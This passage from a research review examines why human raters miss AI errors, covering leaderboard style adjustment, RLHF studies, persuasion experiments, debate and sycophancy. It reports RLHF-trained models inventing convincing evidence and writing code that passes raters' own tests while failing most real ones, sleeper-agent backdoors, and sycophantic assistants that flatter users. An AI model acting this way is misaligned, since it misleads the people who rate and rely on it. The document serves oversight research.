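|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 13.0% |

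About 61% of participants missed an omission, twice the miss rate for contradictions. The 39% detection rate may be too high, since 15.5% of people also reported an error in reasoning that had none, and some of the reported omissions were probably guesses too.

Park and colleagues note that an omission leaves readers nothing to point at. They also suggest that readers routinely fill in steps that a speaker leaves out as obvious, and may not check whether those steps were justified. Language models that took the same test also did worst on omissions.

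If a reader correctly fills in an obvious missing step, the omission does no harm, and calling it a missed failure is a bit severe. The edits were also artificial, and assistants don't typically make moral judgements about images. A missing fact can be much more serious than a missing inference. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often omitted important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted.

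Tone had a smaller effect than the type of error. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged items, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, and the effect was largest for omissions. Agreement and trust barely changed with tone. The three percentages seem to include the clean items, because the flawed ones alone averaged 58%. Part of the effect could therefore be that a confident tone makes people less willing to report errors, whether or not there are any, just as long explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong answers. That reluctance would still make raters miss more failures.

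People who missed an error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, about the same as people who read reasoning without errors. Those who noticed an error gave averages of 3.30 and 1.99. This difference doesn't establish that noticing errors reduces trust, because people who disagreed with the verdict from the start may have looked harder for errors.

### What people say they want and what they reward

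If raters knew what swayed them, developers could just ask them. Chen and colleagues compared what people said they valued with how they rated responses, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important various qualities were to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 on average, factual and informative content at 89, and good writing at 87. The survey did not ask about length.

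Among the twelve textual features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, and after adjusting for which model wrote them, a response that was one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9, and words of caution with almost none. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.1 fewer points. Longer responses also received higher ratings when people compared two responses from the same model later in a conversation, but the difference fell to 1.8 points.

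This does not show that length biased the raters. The median response had only 57 words, so an extra sentence may well have contained something the user needed. Nobody checked whether the responses were true, so the data can't be used to calculate how often raters missed errors.

Participants who said they cared most about a particular quality did not give noticeably more weight to the textual feature the researchers had chosen to represent it, such as the density of names and numbers for factual content. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality, so their ratings reflected their stated priorities at the level of impressions. Longer responses also seemed more factual, however, so a rater who tries to reward accuracy can end up rewarding length.

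Asking raters to explain their choices would probably not reveal what sways them. Participants' reasons closely matched their impressions of the chosen response but had very little connection with its measured features, including length. Concrete complaints were more useful, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

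None of these studies compares an older model with a newer one on a matched set of errors. The experiments on tone and explanation length show that presentation can change what readers catch when the model stays the same, so it can disguise errors, but they don't show that this effect has grown. The texts came from models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and GPT-4V. If most assistants have since come to sound confident, that tone might raise the miss rate for all of them without creating a difference between this year's model and last year's. PRISM covers 21 models but has no ground truth.

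### Taking style out of a ranking

Public leaderboards compare models on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The votes go into the Bradley–Terry model described in the opening section, which gives each assistant a strength. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the Arena added terms for style:

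P(users prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + style term))

The style term is a weighted sum of four differences between the answers, in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. Each difference is relative:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the formula gives an absolute value of 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520, where it gives 0.02. After putting the differences on a common scale, the analysts estimate the style weights and the models' strengths together from all the votes. They then rank the models by strength alone, which amounts to estimating how the votes would have gone if both answers had the same style.

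Suppose assistant A beats assistant B in 60% of votes. The log-odds of A winning are ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.405. If A's more popular style adds 0.30 to the log-odds, subtracting it leaves 0.105, and A's adjusted win rate is 1 / (1 + e^−0.105), or about 53%. If B's style were more popular by the same amount, A's adjusted win rate would rise to about 67%.

An adjustment of that size is realistic. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, so a length advantage of 1.2 units on the common scale would account for the whole 0.30. The weights for headers, lists and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS adjusted for style, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Presentation had apparently raised the smaller models' scores considerably.

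The weights depend on the users and the models. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports larger weights for lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) than for length (0.17), but from only 795 votes on ten models.

Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users had asked the assistant to insult them. Adjusting for tone lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which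 Arena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This is consistent with selection, since a model that its developer had tuned to people's preferences owed part of its rank to cheerfulness, but it does not show that the model made more mistakes.

Automated judges need a similar correction. AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

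P(judge prefers the model) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model term + length term + instruction term))

The model term is the general difference in strength between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for one of them being better at certain kinds of task. The length term is a weight multiplied by tanh(length difference / its standard deviation). The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra words barely change the length term. To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction and take the average.

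A test of the adjustment compared the normal answers of the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, with those it gave when told to be more concise or more detailed. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. The adjustment narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

Without a safeguard, a developer could exploit the formula by making a model cut its answers short whenever it was likely to do badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity, and setting the length term to zero would remove their effect on the score. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large length weights, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

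The adjustment also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance can't be ruled out (p = 0.07). The gain suggests that the judge had favoured length more than human voters did. But the Arena ranking came from ordinary votes, and those voters also favoured length, so closer agreement with it doesn't show that the bias is gone.

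### What the adjustment gets wrong

Clear writing and enough detail are part of a good answer, but a regression on votes cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for the useful content that made an answer longer. Suppose an assistant adds two sentences of warning whenever a tax rule has an exception. If users generally prefer answers with such warnings, the regression will attribute some of that preference to length, and the adjustment will then deduct it from the assistant's score. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and more often right.

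Loading time is an even clearer case. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear, and suggested that people might take the wait as a sign of careful thought. Sometimes they are right, since versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering were slower but beat the faster versions on difficult requests. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th, which also removed some of the credit for its better answers.

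Votes alone can't show how much of the effect of style is deserved. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines a French arena called Compar:IA, where style control lowered the ratings of models that formatted their answers heavily and raised those of models that used little formatting. The correlation between formatting and the change in rating was −0.98. The adjustment would produce this pattern if formatting merely charmed raters, but also if better models organised their answers better. *What Wins a Vote?* concludes that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed can distinguish between these explanations.

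The test of explanation length by Steyvers and colleagues comes close to such an experiment, and its result supports adjusting for length, because the added words raised readers' confidence without making them any better at spotting wrong answers. But the answers in that test were only a letter or a couple of words, and the explanations were there to support them. In a set of instructions for wiring a plug, the text is largely the answer itself, so it would be a mistake to apply the same correction.

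The adjustment can also leave part of a model's style advantage in place. In *RSI Arena*, style control lowered the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating only from 0.78 to 0.72. The better models may really have written longer answers, or a few counts of words and bullet points may be a crude measure of style, but ten models are too few to tell.

Failures that don't affect style are a more serious problem, because adjusting for style can't correct for them. Suppose two versions of the memo about the company logo have the same length, headings and tone. In one, the assistant questions whether the logo caused the fall in sales, while in the other it assumes so and uses the space for a schedule. The style term is zero because the two versions match on every style measure. If 60% of users prefer the version with the schedule, its adjusted win rate is still 60%.

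The adjustment can even lower the score of the better memo. Suppose the first memo has the same schedule and also a paragraph questioning the cause. That paragraph makes the memo better, but it also makes it longer, so the adjustment lowers its score. Adjusting for tone might help if the doubts made the memo sound less cheerful, but only by luck. A response that confidently stated a false figure, in the same plain prose as the response it was compared with, would keep every vote the figure had won it, because no term in the formula depends on whether the figure is true.

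## Do training and scale make wrong answers more convincing?

Adjusting votes for length and layout does not correct for well-argued errors, so it matters whether the methods that improve assistants also make their errors more convincing. From one generation to the next, models usually get larger and developers usually revise the post-training, which is everything they do to a model after it has learned to predict text, including RLHF. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate in a finished product, but some experiments have varied one and held the other fixed.

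### Raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (there were 34 on average).

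The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. After training them to imitate good examples, the researchers applied RLHF with one of three rewards. For the passages, one reward came from a model trained on human judges' verdicts in Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and another came from a model trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its set. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

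People then did the final rating. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

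| | Passages, reward from judges' verdicts | Passages, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers' correctness barely changed. Raters approved more answers because they approved more wrong ones, and in the first column their judgments ended up less accurate than chance.

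Wen and colleagues do not give the undetected failure rate, but its change follows from the other figures. Approvals include right answers and wrong ones. Mistaken verdicts are wrong answers that raters approved and right answers that they rejected. Adding the two counts every approved wrong answer twice and every right answer once:

approval rate + rate of mistaken verdicts = 2 × undetected failure rate + share of right answers

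If the share of right answers stays the same, the undetected failure rate rises by half the combined increase on the left, or about 11 points in the first column, 8 in the second and 14 in the third. So more errors got past the raters in total, as expected from the selection argument.

The miss rates in the table cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. The passage questions had only two possible answers, so the model must have argued for the same false answer both times, and only the argument differed. This comparison is very close to the direct test of disguise proposed in the section on formal arguments. The programming result could also reflect a change in the kinds of error, because two wrong programs can contain different bugs.

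Inattention does not explain the results. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). Most raters got worse, including 71% and 76% of the readers in the two passage settings and 90% of the students. But with only ten students, the programming result is barely significant by the conventional standard (p = 0.049).

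### How the wrong answers changed

Before RLHF, the passage model often made mistakes that were easy to notice, such as defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, or supporting its choice with evidence unrelated to the question. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the inventions were more believable. For one question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the rater mentioned the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

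After RLHF, the wrong programs changed in three ways. They more often passed every test a rater wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first. They contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters who could not follow the code relied on their tests. In one example, the pre-RLHF program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the post-RLHF program passed only 26.8%, yet the later program passed all the rater's own tests. The second change is an example of composition and the third of disguise. The first is what one would expect from rewarding programs for passing two easy tests.

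Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true verdict as the reward. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the passages, the model learned to pick better answers without learning to argue for them, and raters often marked themselves unsure. Since the training algorithm was the same, this suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the larger rise in misses.

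The researchers then tested whether a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, could detect the errors. Earlier researchers had built one from the difference in that activity when an assistant answers "yes" and "no" to whether it is a helpful AI. Their probe correctly ranked a flawed program against a sound one 99.3% of the time when the programs came from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the request. On the programs from the RLHF-trained model, even an improved version of the probe did little better than guessing.

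A plausible reason is that a sleeper agent has two modes, and the probe detects the switch between them. A model that has only learned which programs win approval may not internally distinguish bad programs from good ones. The test covered one family of probes on one small model, so it doesn't rule out better probes. It does show that a detector's success on deliberately planted bad behaviour is weak evidence that it will find errors that arise on their own.

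### Whether the training was typical

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found serious faults in its code. The raters had the whole passage, but during RLHF the code cut the model's copy to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story.

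A model in this position can't learn to be right, and a reward model in the same position can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the model can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, and then argued for it. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time. This makes the flat accuracy in the original study, which went from about 52% to about 50%, much less surprising. A model that always answers B will be right about half the time if the correct letters are balanced.

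Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup in one of the three settings, the one that used passages and a reward model trained on general preferences. They gave the full story to both the assistant and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The critics also ran a version that kept the new model and prompt but put the two faults back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for nearly all of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompt. The critics had the computing budget for only one run at a time and did not test the model and prompt changes separately.

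The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards writing dense programs. That could account for some of the unreadable programs, but it seems less likely to explain the whole rise in misses, since most descriptions were complete and the reward still depended on running the program.

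According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since a person with a few minutes cannot check a long article either, and the judges in the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues had not read the stories. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software, though the largest developers may have the resources to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help. Software checked the speakers' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones. They also object that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix does list the training inputs as the question and the answer options, without the passage, but this is easy to overlook, and the appendix does not mention that the code cut anything.

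The critics are more convincing about what the experiment represents. Wen and colleagues presented it as a study of standard practice, but few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about a text it cannot read. The experiment is better evidence about what RLHF does when neither the model nor the reward has the information needed to settle a question. This also happens in ordinary use, such as when a manager asks why sales fell but attaches no sales figures.

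The human measurements still hold for the models whose answers the raters read. Raters who had the passage, three minutes and a reason to be careful approved about 70% of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so we don't know how often raters would miss the repaired model's errors. The rate could be higher, because a model with access to the story can support a wrong answer with real quotations.

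A rise in the miss rate did not necessarily mean more undetected failures, though. Suppose raters had missed 46.7% of the repaired model's errors before training, as they did for the original model. Since 51% of its answers were wrong before training, about 24% of all answers would have been undetected failures. After training, only 28% of answers were wrong, so raters would have had to miss more than 85% of them for the share of undetected failures to rise.

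### Scale and post-training

Persuasion studies measure how far a text or conversation moves people's opinions, usually on matters with no correct answer. Participants aren't asked to look for errors, so the results are not miss rates. These studies are still useful here because they cover many more models, including much larger ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) was an early comparison of model generations. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated the claim again. The claims covered topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Among both small and large models, each new generation of Claude shifted readers' ratings more than the last, and the effect of Claude 3 Opus's arguments was statistically indistinguishable from that of human-written ones.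 But the generations differed in size, data and post-training, so the comparison could not show which of these mattered.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of training and scale in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models, which had instructions to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale and compared participants with people who had no such conversation. They also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

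To isolate scale, they gave a range of open models identical post-training. To isolate post-training, they compared versions of the same model.

| What changed | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training, same post-training | +1.8 points | Increase |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
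| Choosing each reply with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |
| Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when post-training stayed the same. The losses in accuracy came from post-training and prompting. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, there was no reliable relation between size and persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet they differed in persuasion by more than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

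The reward-model result is especially relevant because the method resembles selection in RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, an assistant wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Nothing in this procedure favoured false claims, yet the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. That is much smaller than the changes Wen and colleagues saw in their raters, but the setup doesn't have the faults that Chandna and colleagues found.

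Falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people. The strongest predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and each extra claim went with another 0.3 points. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of packing in claims. (Anthropic had found the opposite in its earlier study, where the most persuasive prompt was one that allowed the model to make things up, but those were short written arguments with no chance to answer back.)

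An unintended side effect can be as bad as deliberate deception for someone trying to catch errors. When told to argue from facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Only 62% were accurate, so at least nine were inaccurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten claims, 78% of them accurate, which leaves about two inaccurate ones. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which seems too short for a participant to check 25 claims.

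Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 people in the second half of 2025. All of them moved opinions more than real campaign advertisements did. Conversations raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the conversations typically ran to seven turns and the advertisement was a video of at most a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

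The newer models also differed considerably from one another. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. All four were leading models from the same year, so the differences probably come more from their developers' training choices than from general capability. An instruction to argue from facts seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Evidently, the rule that more facts persuade more people doesn't hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le did not check whether the models' claims were true, so we can't tell from their data whether the more persuasive models were also less accurate.

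### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Quiz questions, unlike political opinions, have a ground truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten two-choice questions for money while chatting with a partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Human partners earned a bonus for succeeding, and the quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

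| | Claude | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers who followed an argument for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers who followed an argument for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy after arguments for right answers (70.2% without a partner) | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy after arguments for wrong answers | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than human partners, by about 3 percentage points for right answers and 10 for wrong ones. Much of the difference between those leads probably comes from a ceiling effect rather than a special talent for deception, since people already followed 85% of good advice, which left less room for improvement. In log-odds, the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, the leads were closer, at about 0.31 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

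Whether such a partner helps depends on how often it is right. Claude's arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered it by 15.1. The two effects cancel out when it argues for the right answer about 55% of the time. Above that rate, its arguments improve accuracy overall, if people respond as they did in the experiment. They may respond differently to an adviser that is nearly always right, because they would trust it more, and its rare errors should then be harder to resist.

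Changes over the course of the quiz give some support to this. Quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude's wrong arguments, by about 1.6 points per question, but little or no less likely to follow its right ones. After a quiz taker had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, overall compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Similar experiences with human partners made no clear difference. So people can learn to distrust a fluent adviser, but this one was wrong half the time, which gave them many chances to notice.

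Claude's messages contained more words of absolute certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and these statistically accounted for part of its advantage. This fits the earlier experiment in which crowdworkers overlooked most errors in assertive text. Such words can't be the whole explanation, because the model DeepSeek v3 used them even more often and was less persuasive than Claude. DeepSeek was still more persuasive than human partners when arguing for wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2% on the questions both groups saw.

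### When someone argues back

In all of these experiments, the reader heard only one side. Khan and colleagues compared that arrangement with debate. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between the answers. In the one-sided version, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

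| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

The researchers varied persuasiveness by using different models and by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument, from which another model picked the most convincing. With an automated judge, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while more persuasive lone advisers led to fewer. Human judges saw only strong debaters and advisers, so the researchers did not test this trend on them. But like the automated judge, they were misled most often by a lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer.

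Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a lone adviser's eloquence adds 2 to the log-odds that a judge accepts their answer, and the evidence adds 0.5 if the answer is right and subtracts 0.5 if it is wrong. The judge then accepts a right answer 92% of the time and a wrong one 82% of the time. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge reaches the correct verdict in only 55% of cases, compared with 62% if the adviser had no eloquence.

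If two equally eloquent speakers defend opposite answers, their eloquence cancels out, leaving a difference of 1 in log-odds that comes entirely from the evidence. The judge is then right 73% of the time, however eloquent the speakers are.

This explains why eloquence might do no harm in a debate, but not why it helped. Khan and colleagues found that as debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. An opponent who has read the story can quote the line that a false account leaves out, and a better debater is more likely to find it. The most common cause of a wrong human verdict was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. When a lone adviser defends a wrong answer, there is no opponent to quote the missing line, so the judge has to guess what to ask for, and many judges guessed poorly.

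The result depends on some favourable conditions. Exactly one of the two answers was right, and a debater always defended it. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story; without it, a debater could have invented a different plot. The judges could have understood the story but were not shown it. RLHF had already trained the models to be fairly honest, which may have made them poor at defending falsehoods. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training models, with AI feedback in place of human ratings.

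Ordinary comparisons of two responses lack the rebuttals that make debates useful to a rater. When both responses contain the same error, as the memos that blamed the company logo did, the rater sees no argument against it.

### Comparing models that differ in accuracy and eloquence

Because persuasion pushes people towards right and wrong answers alike, approval is a poor way to compare two models that differ in both accuracy and eloquence. The approval rate mixes the two:

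approval rate = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × miss rate

Take a plain model and an eloquent one, with invented figures:

| | Plain model | Eloquent model | Eloquent and more accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Raters approve right answers | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Raters approve wrong answers (miss rate) | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate | 78% | 84.5% | 89.8% |
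| Undetected failure rate | 6% | 18% | 9% |

The eloquent model in the second column gets more approval than the plain one, although it is wrong 50% more often and raters miss three times as many of its errors. Anyone who assumed that raters treated both models alike would conclude from its 84.5% approval that it was right about 91% of the time.

In the third column, the model is both better and more eloquent, as the larger models in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were. Approval ranks the two models correctly but greatly exaggerates the gap. The same reasoning as before would put the third model's accuracy above 99%, when it is actually 85%. The third model fails less often than the plain model, but its undetected failure rate is higher. A developer who looked only at approval would see progress in both cases.

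Researchers can remove the difference in accuracy by assigning each speaker right and wrong answers to defend equally often, as Khan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. The speakers then differ only in eloquence. Wen and colleagues avoided the artificiality of assigned falsehoods by comparing the models' own mistakes on questions that both versions got wrong. That worked well because the two versions were about equally accurate. If one model is much stronger, the questions that both get wrong will mostly be hard ones, on which raters may miss many errors whichever model wrote the answer. The comparison then excludes the weaker model's many errors on easier questions, which raters would have caught most often.

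## Do users notice when an assistant merely goes along with them?

In the quiz and debate experiments, a model often argued for an answer that its reader did not yet hold. A sycophantic assistant supports a view that the user already holds, so the user has less reason to check what it says. Several recent experiments compared assistants that agree readily with assistants that do not. Nearly all of them measured how much people liked the assistant or how it changed their decisions. Whether people noticed the agreement is a separate question, and the miss rate can't answer it, because it mixes people who overlook a defect with people who see it and approve anyway:

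miss rate = share who don't notice × their approval rate + share who notice × their approval rate

Suppose 25% of users notice that an assistant has merely gone along with them. If 15% of those users approve of the response anyway, along with 75% of those who don't notice, the miss rate (the share of all users who approve) is 60%. The miss rate is also 60% if 80% of users notice and 55% of them approve, along with 80% of the rest. A warning that made everyone notice would cut the miss rate to 15% in the first case but only to 55% in the second, because most users who notice in that case don't mind.

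### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. They measured how often a response endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

| Requests | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions asking for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
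| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful actions | no comparison | 47% |

The headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is almost certainly in percentage points, because the paper's charts label each bar with its difference from the human rate, even for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero and a relative increase can't be calculated. It is also close to the average of the 48-point gap on advice questions and the 51-point gap on Reddit posts. On the advice questions, models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did, whereas a 49% relative increase would put the models at about 58% (1.49 times the human rate of 39%).

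These rates cover only responses that clearly took a side, which a typical model gave to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. In the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), human annotators could reliably tell open endorsement from open disapproval, but not implicit endorsement from neutrality. The main figures therefore leave out most of the responses in which an assistant would accept the user's framing.

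The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four quarrels, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Those who had the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreeable advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People nevertheless rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher.

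The closest the study comes to measuring whether people noticed is a count of how many called the assistant objective, fair or unbiased when they wrote freely about it. The share was 7% with the agreeable assistant and 8% with the other, a difference well within chance. This is weak evidence that people failed to notice. Suppose a quarter of participants had noticed the bias and therefore didn't call the assistant objective. The share would have fallen from 8% to 6%, which is hard to tell apart from 7%. Cheng and colleagues also point out that people may have thought the assistant objective without writing it down. (The published paper describes such comments as frequent, which is a stretch for 7%.)

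Distrust didn't protect people either. In one experiment, participants read identical replies but were told that either a person or an AI had written them. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but those replies changed their judgements just as much. Being told who wrote a reply evidently didn't help them see what it left out. In the live chats, the agreeable assistant considered the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

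The main weakness is that the live chats compared the agreeable assistant with one instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had presumably behaved well, so their preference for the agreeable assistant is unsurprising. There was no neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people are swayed by agreement and prefer it to condemnation, but not how often people fail to recognise agreement, or recognise it and don't mind.

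### More agreement than the default earns no extra approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used less extreme alternatives. They tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three sets of instructions and with none. They instructed the objective version to put accuracy first and to disagree respectfully when it had reason to, and the two sycophantic versions to support the user, either mildly or strongly.

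The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions and argued for different ones. Another test used a set of prompts designed to measure framing acceptance. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and rated it on five-point scales.

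| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge, without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Respect, compared with the objective version | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with the objective version | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

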